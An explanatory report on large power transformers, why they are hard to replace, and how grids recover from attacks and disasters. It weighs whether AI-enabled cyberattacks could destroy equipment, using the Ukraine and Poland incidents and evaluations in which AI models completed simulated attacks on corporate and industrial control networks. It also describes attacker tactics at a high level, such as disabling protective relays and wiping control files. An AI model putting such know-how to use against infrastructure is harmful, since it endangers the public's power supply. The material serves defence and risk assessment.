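# Replacing large power transformers and other critical grid equipment after an attack or disaster

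## What large power transformers do and why they are hard to replace

A large power transformer raises or lowers the voltage of electricity moving in bulk between power plants, long-distance lines and the networks that serve towns. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Electric Grid Supply Chain Deep Dive Assessment* (2022) sets the threshold for "large" at 100 megavolt-amperes (MVA), and the department estimates that over 90 percent of the power Americans consume passes through at least one of these transformers. A megavolt-ampere can be treated as roughly a megawatt here, so even the smallest of them can carry the average demand of about 80,000 American homes. Manufacturers build most of them to order, so a utility that loses one and has no compatible spare may wait years for a replacement. That wait is tolerable when one transformer fails, but much less so when an attack or a storm destroys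 a dozen.

### From the power plant to the socket

Power plants in the United States generally produce electricity at 5 to 34.5 kilovolts (kV), according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Large Power Transformers and the U.S. Electric Grid* (2014). A generator step-up transformer beside the plant raises the voltage to between 115 and 765 kV for long-distance transmission. Near customers, other transformers lower it to 15 to 34.5 kV for local distribution, and a small transformer then lowers it to 120 volts for household sockets.

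Transformers raise the voltage for transmission and lower it again for use because high voltage reduces the energy that lines lose as heat. The power a line carries is voltage times current, while the heat it wastes grows with the square of the current. A plant sending out 500 megawatts would need a current of 25,000 amperes at 20 kV (ignoring the complications of three-phase power), but only 1,000 at 500 kV. The higher voltage cuts the current by a factor of 25 and the loss in the same wire by a factor of 625. Even with high voltages, about 6 percent of American electricity is lost in transit, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *How the Electricity Grid Works*. Without the step-up transformer, the plant has no practical way to deliver its output, even if its turbines still work.

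Large transformers serve as generator step-up units, as network transformers that join two transmission systems running at different voltages, and as step-down units that feed local networks. Many network transformers are autotransformers, in which the two voltage levels share part of one winding.

Apart from the step-up units at power plants, nearly all large power transformers are in substations, fenced yards where power lines meet and utilities change voltage or switch circuits. According to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), substations also contain switching, protection and control equipment, capacitors and voltage regulators. Circuit breakers and protective relays matter most for what follows. Breakers cut the current, and relays detect a fault and signal the breakers to open before it damages expensive equipment.

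Bulk power travels in three phases, on three sets of wires. *Electricity Grid* (2023), a Government Accountability Office (GAO) audit for Congress, explains that a utility can put all three phases through one large transformer or use a bank of three single-phase units. The choice affects recovery because each single-phase unit is lighter than a three-phase transformer of the same total rating as the bank, and one spare can replace any of the three.

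### Inside the tank

A transformer has two coils of wire, called windings, around a steel core. Alternating current in one coil creates a changing magnetic field in the core, which produces a voltage in the other coil. Each coil's voltage is proportional to its number of turns, so a coil with ten times as many turns as the other has ten times the voltage.

The core makes up about 40 percent of a transformer's weight, steel pipework and fabrications 21 percent, oil 19 percent and copper 16 percent, according to the Department of Energy's 2022 assessment. These shares are a rough guide, because they seem to describe a transformer smaller than most of those discussed here. Manufacturers told the department that a core weighs 55,000 to 70,000 pounds, which at 40 percent implies a total weight of 70 to 90 tons.

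The core is made of thin sheets of grain-oriented electrical steel, a silicon steel whose crystal structure lets it magnetize with little energy loss. Workers cut the sheets to shape, anneal them and stack them with insulation between some of the layers. They make the windings by hand from insulated copper in a temperature-controlled clean room, with pressboard spacers to let the oil through.

Paper and pressboard insulation adds little to a transformer's weight but a good deal to the time it takes to build. Moisture weakens the insulation, so the factory dries the core and windings in an oven. The tank has to be finished before the drying ends, or the insulation will start absorbing water again. A little dust at final assembly can spoil the result. The factory tests the voltage ratio, power rating and impedance only after assembly. Extra staff can speed up some of this work, but the steps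 have to be done in order, which limits how much time can be saved.

Oil fills the tank, insulating the live parts and carrying heat to the radiators. A smaller tank above, the conservator, takes up the oil as it expands, and a rubber-like bladder inside it keeps air away from the oil. Heat slowly destroys the paper insulation, and the condition of the insulation largely determines how long a transformer lasts.

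Bushings carry the conductors through the tank wall to the lines outside. A bushing is usually a metal conductor wrapped in oil-soaked paper inside a porcelain shell. The tap changer makes small adjustments to the output voltage by changing the number of winding turns in use. Tap changers that operate under load have their own oil compartment because their arcs would contaminate the oil in the main tank.

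Repair time depends heavily on which part is damaged. Crews can often replace a bushing or radiator on site if they have the part, and GAO found utilities that keep spare bushings for such repairs. Without a spare, the wait can be long. One industry source told the Department of Energy for its 2014 study that high-voltage bushings took up to five months to arrive, and another said manufacturers usually customize them for each transformer. Damage to the core or windings is much more serious because reaching them requires taking the transformer apart, which usually means factory repair or a new transformer.

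### The American fleet

Nobody has an exact count of large power transformers in the United States. The usual figure, 4,900 to 6,799, comes from the Department of Energy's 2022 assessment, and a July 2024 department report repeated it. The two numbers are separate counts from one 2014 database, which analysts found had 6,799 transformers rated at 100 MVA or more and 4,900 with a voltage of 230 kV or more. The higher number is the relevant one under the department's definition. Both counts leave out Texas, which runs a separate grid, and both are now twelve years old. American buyers acquired about 750 large units in 2019 alone, though some of these may be smaller machines because trade figures sometimes start at 60 MVA. The true number today is probably above 6,799.

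The age figure is also uncertain. The department gave an average of 38 to 40 years in 2014, with 70 percent of units at least 25 years old, and still gave about 40 years in 2022 and 2024. Owners could have replaced enough transformers to keep the average steady, but the department was probably repeating an old estimate. ABB's *Novel Concept for Flexible and Resilient Large Power Transformers* (2018), a manufacturer's study for the department, put more than a third of American transformers at over 50 years old. Old insulation is less able to withstand the extra load when a transformer has to take over from a failed one nearby.

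The July 2024 report puts the weight of a large power transformer at 150 to 400 tons. The estimates below date from 2011 and appear in the department's 2014 study. Prices have changed since that study, but the physics has not, so the estimates are still useful.

| Use | Voltages (kV) | Rating (MVA) | Approximate weight (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission, three-phase | 230 to 115 | 300 | 170 |
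| Transmission, three-phase | 345 to 138 | 500 | 335 |
| Transmission, three-phase | 765 to 138 | 750 | 410 |
| Transmission, single-phase | 765 to 345 | 500 | 235 |
| Generator step-up, three-phase | 13.8 to 345 | 300 | 185 |
| Generator step-up, single-phase | 26 to 765 | 500 | 325 |

The heaviest of these measures about 56 by 40 feet and stands 45 feet high.

### Why almost no two are alike

Factories make about 1.3 large transformers per design. *Innovation for the Transformer Supply Chain* (Pereira, April 2026), a Department of Energy presentation, still uses this number, which goes back at least to an unnamed industry source in the 2014 study. The number may be out of date, but nothing in the newer material contradicts the general point that factories build few transformers to each design.

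Transformers vary partly because utilities built their systems separately and chose their own voltages. ABB counted about 500 voltage combinations and distinct designs between 69 and 500 kV. A replacement also has to match the old unit's power rating, fit the surrounding equipment and have a suitable impedance, which governs how current divides between parallel transformers and how large fault currents become.

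Buyers also have a good financial reason to order a transformer designed to suit one site's load exactly. A transformer runs continuously for decades, and its owner pays for the energy it wastes. ABB's cost model uses an electricity price of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour rising 1 percent a year, a 5 percent discount rate, a 30-year life and an average load of half the rating. Under these assumptions, a 300 MVA transformer that loses an extra tenth of a percent of the power passing through it costs its owner about $130,000 a year, or some $2.3 million in present value. The 2011 factory price of a unit that size was about $2 million. In designing the unit, the manufacturer balances the steel and copper used against energy losses, labor, the limits of its plant and the size that can be transported to the site.

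The grid may not need so many designs. Five voltage pairs account for more than 3,100 of the transformers in ABB's tally, roughly half the fleet or somewhat more. But manufacturers have little reason to build for stock when the next customer will want a different design. Utilities told GAO that a transformer can cost up to $10 million, plus hundreds of thousands to move it. Some utilities cannot afford to keep a spare. In May 2026, the Department of Energy wrote to GAO that research into common configurations was still under way.

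### Restarting a grid and replacing its equipment

An outage can run on either of two clocks, and much confusion about attacks on the grid comes from mixing them up.

Restarting a grid whose equipment is intact takes hours or days, which is faster than replacing damaged equipment. In most large blackouts, the relays work as intended and disconnect lines and generators before the disturbance can ruin them. Operators then start power plants, energize lines section by section and reconnect customers in step with the available supply. This is delicate work. If the whole region has lost power, they need a black start, which begins with plants that can start without outside electricity.

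After a large power transformer is destroyed, replacing it takes weeks if a compatible spare exists and crews can get it to the site, but years if the utility must order a new one. Buyers now wait years for transformers they used to get in months, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Transformers in the Age of Electricity* (2026).

The time it takes to replace a transformer does not by itself determine how long customers lose power. If a city loses one of the two substations that supply it, operators may restore power to everyone within a day through the other, even if replacing the lost equipment takes two years. If the lost substation was the only supply, its customers must wait for a spare, a temporary line or some other improvised fix. Some utilities own mobile substations on flatbed trailers, but Department of Energy officials cautioned GAO that the transformers in these may differ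 significantly from the large ones they would temporarily replace.

This distinction matters for AI-enabled attacks, in which AI does, or greatly speeds up, a substantial part of the work. An attack that used control systems to open breakers over a wide area could cut off power to millions of people, but only for hours or days. A smaller attack that destroyed a handful of transformers could cause less disruption on the first evening but far more over the following year. AI might help an attacker plan and a defender restart the grid, but it does much less to speed up winding, drying and shipping a new coil, so the time needed to replace destroyed equipment works against the defender.

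### Redundancy and where it runs out

Grids lose transformers to age, lightning and faults, usually without a blackout, because planners allow for such losses. In North America, they design the transmission system to keep running after the loss of any one major element, whether a line, a generator or a transformer. Engineers call this the N-1 criterion, meaning N elements minus one. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation writes the mandatory reliability standards, and a federal regulator approves them.

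A substation with a peak demand of 300 MVA might have two 300 MVA transformers, each running at half load. If one fails, the other takes over and customers see at most a flicker, but a second failure would leave the substation without a working transformer.

When one transformer fails, the risk that the remaining one also fails before a replacement arrives grows with the wait. If a transformer has a 1 percent chance of failing in a given year, that risk is about 0.04 percent with a two-week wait and 2 percent, or fifty times higher, with a two-year wait. The remaining transformer may also run hotter than before, which would raise the risk further. Longer delivery times have thus made the grid less secure, even where the number of transformers has not changed.

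That calculation assumes that transformers fail independently, which is reasonable for failures from old age but a poor assumption for disasters. A flood or fire can disable several transformers in the same yard, and an attacker can attack several targets on the same night. In December 2022, a physical attack on two substations in North Carolina left about 45,000 customers without power.

Losing a second transformer does not always collapse a grid, because planners usually size grids for the hottest or coldest days of the year. On a mild April night, a grid can run without far more than one of its transformers. The same losses during a July heat wave could force operators to impose rolling blackouts, and a transformer lost in April may not have been replaced by then.

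## Judging what an AI-enabled attack could physically damage

Just after an attack, operators may know only that a substation is offline. An assessor first has to establish whether the attack switched the equipment off, disabled its controls or destroyed it, because that largely determines whether recovery takes hours, months or years.

If the attack only opened circuit breakers, operators can close them again once they trust their controls. If it disabled controls, the heavy equipment still works, but some of the computers, relays or communication links that run it do not. Crews can often keep power flowing by working the switches by hand while technicians reload or replace the damaged devices. Those repairs may take days at one site and months across many. The utility needs a spare transformer, or has to wait for a factory to build one, only if the attack ruined a part such as the transformer's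 windings.

A transformer that has tripped offline looks much the same from outside whether or not its windings have burned. To find out, engineers read the relays' records of the event, test the oil for gases given off by arcing and overheated paper, and compare electrical measurements with earlier ones. These checks usually take between a few hours and a few days. If an attack also erases the records, engineers lose their quickest evidence, and a cautious owner will test every transformer in the yard before energizing any. Damage to controls can therefore slow recovery even where the transformers are fine.

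Explosives can destroy transformers, as missiles and drones have done in Ukraine. It is much less clear whether commands sent over a network can destroy them, and most of the public evidence on AI concerns such cyberattacks.

### The Aurora test

In March 2007, engineers at Idaho National Laboratory tested whether commands alone could wreck heavy machinery. They connected a 27-ton, 2.25-megawatt diesel generator to a power network, then put it under violent mechanical stress by misusing the equipment meant to switch and protect it. The generator shook, smoked and broke down within minutes. The laboratory had set the machine up for the test, so nobody lost power, but the owner of a generator in regular use would have had to replace it.

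The test, known as Aurora, showed that an attacker can destroy at least one kind of machine by sending commands. It is weaker evidence about transformers, because the stress wrecked a spinning machine and transformers have no heavy rotating parts. They fail mainly when excessive current or voltage ruins their insulation or bends their windings. The engineers also had permission, knew the generator thoroughly and had nobody trying to stop them. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation later alerted utilities to the problem, and manufacturers sell protection against it, but outsiders cannot easily tell how many owners have installed it.

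### Ukraine in 2015 and 2016

On December 23, 2015, attackers broke into the control systems of three Ukrainian distribution companies and opened breakers at about 30 substations. Around 225,000 customers lost power, for up to six hours according to SecurityWeek. The attackers also corrupted devices that connected the control centers to the substations. Crews restored power that night by driving to the substations and closing the breakers by hand. More than two months later, the companies were still operating some breakers manually. The transformers were undamaged. The harm was limited because staff knew how to run the network by hand and the equipment could still be operated manually.

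A year later, on December 17, 2016, attackers cut off a transmission substation in the Kyiv region. The outage lasted about an hour and affected roughly 200 megawatts, a fifth of the city's consumption, according to OT Security Notes (2026), lecture notes on securing operational technology (OT), the computers that run physical equipment. People had opened the breakers themselves in 2015, but this time malicious software called CrashOverride, or Industroyer, did it semi-autonomously. *Anatomy of an attack* (2019), a security conference paper, calls the direct effects "rather unimpressive" compared with what the software might have done.

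Joe Slowik, an analyst at the industrial security company Dragos, later argued that the blackout was only the first step. In *New clues show how Russia's grid hackers aimed for physical destruction*, he says the attackers wanted "to do more than turn the lights off for a few hours". The software also erased files, which would slow the restoration, and tried to disable protective relays. Operators hurrying to restore power by hand might then have re-energized the substation without knowing that its protection was gone, and an abnormal current could have damaged equipment before anything disconnected it. The attempt to disable the relays failed, as Dragos acknowledges in its reassessment of the attack.

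Slowik infers the attackers' purpose from their tools and the order in which they used them. The inference is reasonable and explains why they targeted the relays, but the evidence doesn't prove it. Disabling the relays could have led to damage, but that was far from certain, because something else would have had to go wrong during the restart and large transformers usually have several layers of protection, some of them mechanical.

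Even if Slowik has misread the attackers, his argument gives operators a good reason to check the relays before they restore power. If skipping the check carries a 1 percent chance of destroying a transformer that takes two years to replace, the expected loss is about 175 hours of that transformer's service. The check might take a few hours, so it is usually worth the delay, though a hospital running out of generator fuel could change the decision at one substation.

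*CRASHOVERRIDE*, Dragos' original analysis of the software, warns that the attackers built it as a framework they could use against grids in other countries, but also calls defense "doable".

### Poland in December 2025

The attack on Poland reached far more sites. On December 29, 2025, during cold weather and snowstorms, attackers struck more than 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturer and a large combined heat and power plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) from CERT Polska, the national cyber response team, likens the attacks to arson because their purpose was purely destructive.

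The attackers did most of their damage at the substations that connect the wind and solar farms to the grid. They corrupted the built-in software of controllers and deleted system files, following a plan that CERT Polska describes as partially automated. The grid operator lost remote control of the sites, but the farms kept producing electricity. At the large heat and power plant, the attackers spent a long time inside the network before trying to wipe its data, but security software blocked the attempt.

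The public did not learn of another victim until August 2026. According to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026), attackers had also shut down a steam turbine and a water treatment system at a smaller plant that supplies heat to 50,000 residents. The operators responded quickly, so the outage was short and the heat stayed on. Investigators needed more than three months to work out how the attackers had got in.

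CERT Polska's summaries mention no destroyed turbine or transformer. The smaller plant lost equipment that its staff could restart, and the wind and solar farms lost controls that technicians had to reload or replace. The summaries do not give the repair times. Three things limited the harm, and grid operators cannot count on all of them in every attack: generation at the farms did not depend on the remote link, security software worked at one plant, and people reacted quickly at the other.

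Even the attackers' identity is in dispute. CERT Polska blames a group that analysts link to Russia's Federal Security Service, while The Hacker News (2026) notes that the security companies ESET and Dragos had named a different one. Operators have to decide within hours which equipment is safe to energize, long before anyone has a full account of the attack.

### AI in simulated networks and laboratories

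There is no public evidence that AI did a substantial part of the work in any of these attacks. Most evidence of what AI could do comes from tests, which have changed quickly during 2026.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models on simulated computer networks called cyber ranges. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes two ranges, one for a 32-step attack on a corporate network and one for a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the corporate attack, in 3 of 10 attempts, but it could not finish the industrial one. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* points out that this failure reveals little about the model's skill with industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the IT part of the range.

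By May, however, a newer version of the same model had completed the industrial range in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. AISI had estimated in February that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and the spring's models exceeded that trend. A negative result from early 2026 is therefore poor evidence of what current models can do.

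AISI's ranges are easier to attack than a real utility because the model starts with access to the network, no defender tries to remove it, and it isn't penalized for setting off alarms. The ranges also lack the kind of defensive program that stopped the attack on the large plant in Poland.

*AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) describes tests by the consulting firm Booz Allen in an isolated laboratory, where AI models met every objective in eight scenarios and moved equipment within minutes. In one case, they went from breaking in at the network's edge to reaching the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes. The systems were new to the models, which adapted when something blocked them. This is the best public evidence that AI can operate unfamiliar industrial machinery. But breaking a machine is harder than moving it, because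 its protection allows normal movement and is designed to prevent damage.

The security company Frenos tested AI models only on planning. It gave ten models information about possible targets and asked them to work out the steps to an objective, across 2,520 attempts at complete plans. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that three models succeeded about 90 percent of the time, while three others that Frenos also considered to be at the frontier succeeded only 17.9 to 31.9 percent of the time. Frenos did not name the models, so outsiders cannot tell what explains the gap. Its researchers used a fairly simple setup and think a better one would have raised the scores. But a plan that looks complete can still fail if, for example, someone rewired a breaker without updating the drawings.

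Frenos also found that the best foreign open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, succeeded 36.2 percent of the time, more often than those three frontier models. The best American open-weight model succeeded 5.2 percent of the time. Open-weight models matter because their developers cannot cut off a user who misuses them. These models trailed the leading ones on cyber tasks by 6 to 10 months in 2025. AISI has since found a smaller gap, but its comparison did not cover the jump in the spring of 2026.

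The leading developers' own safety documents deal mainly with general hacking. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* announced that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in outside tests on real software and hardware, the model solved 39 percent of "Hard" challenges, compared with 17 percent for an earlier OpenAI model. Neither model solved any "Elite" challenges. Anthropic described Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as the strongest models for cyber tasks it had released. Its supporting evaluations include work on a web browser and open-source software.

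General hacking skills would help an attacker get into a utility's network. Once inside, the attacker would still need to understand the electrical equipment and get past its protection, and general hacking scores are weak evidence of the ability to do either.

### Incidents at real plants in 2026

On August 19, 2026, the National Security Agency and four other American agencies warned of a campaign against programmable logic controllers, small industrial computers that run equipment such as pumps and valves. The attackers were using AI-generated scripts disguised as monitoring tools. The agencies stressed that the threat was active, not theoretical, according to WaterISAC's *Joint Cybersecurity Advisory* (2026). Intelligence Community News' *NSA releases report on active PLC threats* lists energy generation and distribution among the targeted sectors.

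*U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs*, from the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, notes that the agencies had seen mainly reconnaissance, development and testing, with no confirmed destructive attacks. Attacks on American water systems that summer did have physical effects. Hackers changed the water pressure in some towns, and officials told residents to boil their water as a precaution. *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the type of controller named in the warning played a key role in those attacks. That makes AI's involvement plausible but does not establish how much of the work AI did.

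In July, a cyberattack took a small British power plant offline for four days, according to a Telegraph report summarized in *Iran-linked hackers shut down a UK power plant for four days* (Stan, 2026). The newspaper blamed hackers linked to Iran and found no effect on the wider power supply. In late August, the type of plant and the devices involved were still unknown. The shutdown lasted longer than either Ukrainian blackout, but the reason is unclear. The owner may have been repairing damaged controls or only making sure that the attackers had gone. Four days is far too short to build a new large transformer, and these accounts do not attribute the shutdown to AI.

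The real incidents of 2026 are thus much milder than the laboratory results. This may be because working plants are harder targets than laboratories, because attackers have only begun to use the newest models, or because they have been exploring networks without yet trying to break anything. The public evidence is not enough to distinguish between these explanations. The Department of Energy's July 2024 report on large transformers does not help, because the department considered the cyber details sensitive and left them out.

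### More sites or more damage at each site

One of two opposing views is that AI mainly increases the number of sites an attacker can hit at once. Attackers used to have to buy specialized equipment or study manuals before they could do much with it, and experts told Sabin that AI is reducing the time, cost and expertise this takes. Security specialists said much the same to Alspach (2026) in *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats*, but added that AI also gives defenders new ways to protect these systems. If a shortage of skilled people is the attacker's main constraint and AI removes it, preparing to attack fifty substations might take little longer than preparing to attack one.

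The number of transformers an attack damages matters because spares are few. A region with three compatible spares can replace three transformers fairly quickly, but if a fourth also needs replacing, its owner has to order a new one.

Others argue that engineering still keeps damage rare because each site has its own equipment and settings, relays disconnect a transformer before it burns, and people can run much of a grid by hand. The record so far supports this view. Attackers opened breakers in Ukraine and corrupted controllers in Poland, but no cyberattack is publicly known to have destroyed a large power transformer. However, the record covers only a handful of serious attempts, all from a time when attackers needed scarce experts.

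The disagreement comes down to a multiplication. The expected number of destroyed transformers is the number the attacker can reach times the chance of destroying each one. The figures here are only illustrative:

| Transformers reached | Chance of destroying each | Expected number destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 percent | 0.1 |
| 100 | 2 percent | 2 |
| 100 | 20 percent | 20 |

An attacker who reaches twenty times as many transformers goes from probably destroying none to probably destroying about two, a loss that a country with spares can probably absorb. A catastrophe would also require a higher chance of destroying each one reached, and no public test has measured how much AI raises that chance.

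The average loss also doesn't show how likely a very large loss is. If each of the 100 transformers has a separate 2 percent chance of destruction, the chance of losing five or more is about 5 percent. But many sites may use the same model of relay or controller. If one shared flaw decided the outcome everywhere, there might be a 98 percent chance of losing none and a 2 percent chance of losing all 100. The expected loss is two in both cases, but no stock of spares would cover the loss of all 100. Differences between sites make spare transformers hard to find, but they also give some protection, because an attack that works at one site may fail at another.

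Some obstacles protect equipment better than others against attackers who use AI. Unfamiliar equipment and incomplete documents limit what attackers know, and the Booz Allen results suggest that AI is getting good at overcoming such obstacles. A mechanical device that trips a transformer when pressure builds up inside the tank responds to that pressure regardless of the attacker's software. Digital relays fall in between. They react to real currents, but they are also computers, and the attackers in Ukraine in 2016 tried to disable them. The argument that engineering keeps damage rare is therefore strongest where some of the protection does not depend on software, and weakest where an owner has relied on differences between sites to keep attackers out.

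On current evidence, a widespread AI-enabled cyberattack is more likely to leave many sites switched off or without working controls than to destroy dozens of transformers. That could still be a serious problem. If a crew needs two days to restore the controls at one substation, 20 crews would need three days for 30 substations but two months for 600. Staff would have to run the sites by hand until the crews arrived.

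Many organizations are not ready to operate manually for long. In a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organization, only 15 percent of respondents said that their organizations could fully sustain manual operation beyond 48 hours. The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure* (2026) summarizes the November 2026 industry report that gives this figure. An organization that cannot fully sustain manual operation may still keep most of its customers supplied. But the Ukrainian companies worked some of their breakers by hand for more than two months, and few organizations in the survey would expect to do the same without losing some service.

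## Restoring supply by restarting, rerouting and repairing

Long before a replacement transformer arrives, operators can restore power to many customers with the equipment they still have. They restart power plants, send electricity over surviving lines, load the remaining transformers beyond their ratings, ration the available supply and bring in generators, while crews repair what they can on site. How much supply they can restore this way depends mostly on whether another route to the affected customers survived.

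### Restarting a dead grid

Most large power plants need electricity to start. A steam plant must run pumps, fans and controls before it can generate power, and it normally runs them on electricity from the grid. Operators therefore usually begin a black start with hydroelectric plants, which need little power to open their gates, or with gas turbines that have a diesel generator or battery to get them turning.

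Operators first open breakers across the region so that the first plant to restart does not have to supply a whole city at once. They then energize a line from that plant to a larger one and use the power to start the larger plant's pumps and fans. They reconnect customers in blocks, pausing after each one while the generators adjust. This produces an electrical island, a small working grid with its own frequency. Operators usually build several islands at once and then join them. Before closing the breaker between two islands, they match the voltage, frequency and timing of the alternating current, because a poor match can trip lines or strain generators and transformers.

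An island needs customers as well as generators. Bialek (2026) explains in *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* that a lightly loaded line tends to raise voltage, while a heavily loaded one lowers it. If operators energize a long line with few customers on it, the voltage may rise enough to trip the equipment they have just started. Reconnecting too many customers lowers the voltage. After a long outage, heaters, refrigerators and air conditioners start together, so a neighborhood can draw far more power than it did before.

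If a neighboring grid is still running, operators can also restore power inward from the border. This is usually easier, because a large live grid holds the frequency steady while they reconnect customers. Either method needs working transformers along the way, so utilities plan alternative routes between plants.

### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

At 12:33 on April 28, 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all electricity, affecting 55 to 60 million people. Voltage had risen in southern Spain, and protective relays disconnected power plants. Each disconnection raised the voltage further, and the system collapsed in about 90 seconds. Bialek blames Spain's inadequate voltage control and notes that some plants had set their protection to trip too early. But because relays had disconnected the plants, operators had a largely intact system to restart.

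*Blackout and System Restoration on the Iberian Peninsula* (Linnert, Burlakin and colleagues, 2025) reconstructed the recovery from public data within weeks of the blackout. The information on the islands and on when the two transmission grids were fully restored comes from the European investigators' factual report, as later summarized by the trade publication Power Peak Digest.

| Time (Spain) | Progress |
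|---|---|
| 12:33 | Spain and Portugal lose all supply |
| 13:30 | A line from France to Catalonia returns to service |
| 15:30 | Eight black-start islands are working in Spain |
| 23:00 | Spain supplies 51 percent of demand and has energized 70 percent of its transmission substations |
| 00:22 | The Portuguese transmission grid is complete |
| 04:00 | The Spanish transmission grid is complete |
| 07:00 | Spain supplies 99.95 percent of demand |

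Supply to customers in Spain took about 18 and a half hours to return almost completely. The 16 hours that published accounts often give as Spain's recovery time refers to the transmission grid.

France provided 700 megawatts within minutes of reconnecting and later up to 2,000, and Morocco provided 900. Together they could cover only about a ninth of Spanish demand, so most of the power had to come from plants in Spain. Gas plants, which had been producing about 5,000 megawatts before the blackout, increased their output to 12,000, and reservoirs and pumped-storage plants supplied much of the rest. The four Spanish nuclear units that had been running did not help restore supply, and emergency generators ran their cooling systems. In Portugal, operators restarted the grid from a 990-megawatt gas plant in the north and a 159-megawatt hydroelectric plant farther south.

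How long the blackout lasted depended mostly on how many places operators could start from and how carefully they had to join the islands. Some black-start units also failed to start, and several distribution companies and large customers had trouble communicating, according to heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula*. These problems added to the delay. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, made recommendations on black-start capability, testing, communication and reconnection.

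Operators finished the restart weeks before anyone had established the cause. Linnert and colleagues report that the Spanish grid operator soon ruled out a cyberattack, but that a court opened an inquiry into that possibility on April 29. WattClarity's *The Non-Confidential Report (182 pages) into the Iberian blackout* covers the Spanish government's investigation, which found no evidence of a cyberattack. Operators could therefore use their control systems throughout. After an AI-enabled attack on those systems, they might have to check each substation before trusting it, or send people to work the breakers by hand. The Iberian recovery is therefore closer to a best case for recovering from such an attack than to a typical case.

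### Rerouting around a lost substation

When only part of a grid has failed, operators look for other lines that can supply the affected customers. They calculate how power would flow after each possible change, checking that no line or transformer would overheat and that voltage at the far end would stay high enough. They also check whether the new arrangement could survive another failure. Then they open and close switches to reroute the power. This takes minutes if they control the switches remotely and hours if crews have to drive to them.

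Gunfire damaged 17 transformers in an attack on the Metcalf substation in California on April 16, 2013. No customers lost supply, because operators rerouted power around the substation and asked nearby plants to generate more, at an hour when demand was low. The grid had enough spare capacity to do without the substation for the 27 days that repairs took.

The North Hyde substation in west London also had a backup, but it failed in the same incident. According to the *North Hyde Review Final Report* (2025) by Britain's National Energy System Operator (NESO), a bushing failed on one of the substation's three large transformers at 23:21 on March 20, 2025, and set the transformer on fire. Moisture had probably got into the bushing. National Grid, which owned the transformer, had recorded a high moisture reading in 2018 but had not acted on it. A standby transformer took over automatically, and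 nobody lost power at that point.

The fire then damaged the adjacent transformer, which tripped at 23:49. The standby transformer was far enough away to escape damage, but it shared a circuit with the second transformer and shut off at the same moment. The substation's 71,655 customers lost power.

The local distribution company began rerouting at 00:06, and by 00:47 it had reconnected about 42,000 customers through other substations. Progress then slowed as the cables neared capacity. By 04:00 they could carry no more load, and 4,868 households were still without power. To reconnect them, engineers needed part of the North Hyde site, which smoke and firefighting had made unsafe. At 09:49 they energized that part from a neighboring substation, and by 12:24 the company had restored all but two of its customers. Customers of three smaller network companies had power by 15:00.

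Only one of Heathrow Airport's three supply points failed. The airport normally kept the three separate, because a fault on the public grid could otherwise send damaging currents through its cables. The failed supply point fed some terminals, as well as systems that the whole airport needed, so managers closed Heathrow at 01:11. Engineers moved the load to the other two supply points by hand, which the airport's plan expected to take 10 to 12 hours. They energized the main internal substations by 06:25, confirmed power in every terminal at 10:56 and finished the rest of the network at 14:23. Flights resumed at 18:00, according to the Energy Institute's *Heathrow substation fire caused by moisture in electrics*.

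Heathrow had two live supplies throughout but no quick way to use them. NESO thinks automatic switching would at least have shortened the interruption. The time needed to repair the burnt transformer had almost no effect on how long the airport stayed closed.

Gunfire at two substations in Moore County, North Carolina, cut off about 45,000 customers on the evening of December 3, 2022. After a storm, a utility can often reroute power, but "that was not an option in this case", Duke Energy spokesman Jeff Brooks told reporters, according to WYSU (2022). Most customers had to wait until crews repaired or replaced the equipment.

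### Running transformers above their rating

Rerouting often pushes the load on the surviving transformers above their rating, which is the load they are designed to carry continuously. Operators can usually run a healthy transformer at 10 to 20 percent above its rating for a while, because the limit is mainly temperature and the tons of oil and metal in the tank take hours to heat up. Cold weather also helps, because the radiators shed heat more easily.

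Overloading a transformer shortens the life of its insulation. A common rule of thumb is that the paper around the windings ages twice as fast for every 6 degrees Celsius of extra heat. If a 10 percent overload heats the hottest part of the winding by 12 degrees and a 20 percent overload by 24, the paper would age 4 times as fast in the first case and 16 times as fast in the second. A week at 20 percent above the rating would then use up about 16 weeks of insulation life, which most owners would accept to avoid a blackout. Two years at that load would use up 32 years, or most of a transformer's life.

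Demand rises and falls over the day, so the transformer's paper insulation ages more slowly than it would under a constant overload. If the 20 percent overload lasts only four hours a day and the paper ages at the normal rate for the other twenty, the average rate is 3.5 times normal. An owner might accept that for several months, though less readily if the transformer is already old.

Overloading can also cause a sudden failure. Moisture in very hot paper can form bubbles in the oil, and these bubbles insulate poorly and may let an arc through. The bushings, the tap changer or a cable outside the tank may reach its limit before the windings do. Operators therefore watch temperatures closely and reduce the load if the temperatures rise too far, because losing the overloaded transformer as well would be worse than cutting off some customers.

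### Rotating cuts and temporary generators

If supply still falls short, operators ration it. They divide customers into groups by circuit and disconnect each group in turn. With a shortage of 25 percent and four equal groups, each group would lose power for six hours a day, perhaps in three cuts of two hours. Operators usually exempt circuits that serve hospitals or water plants, so everyone else gets longer cuts. If the exempt circuits use a fifth of the power, the other customers lose power for about seven and a half hours a day. Ukrainian operators have had to ration power repeatedly since 2022.

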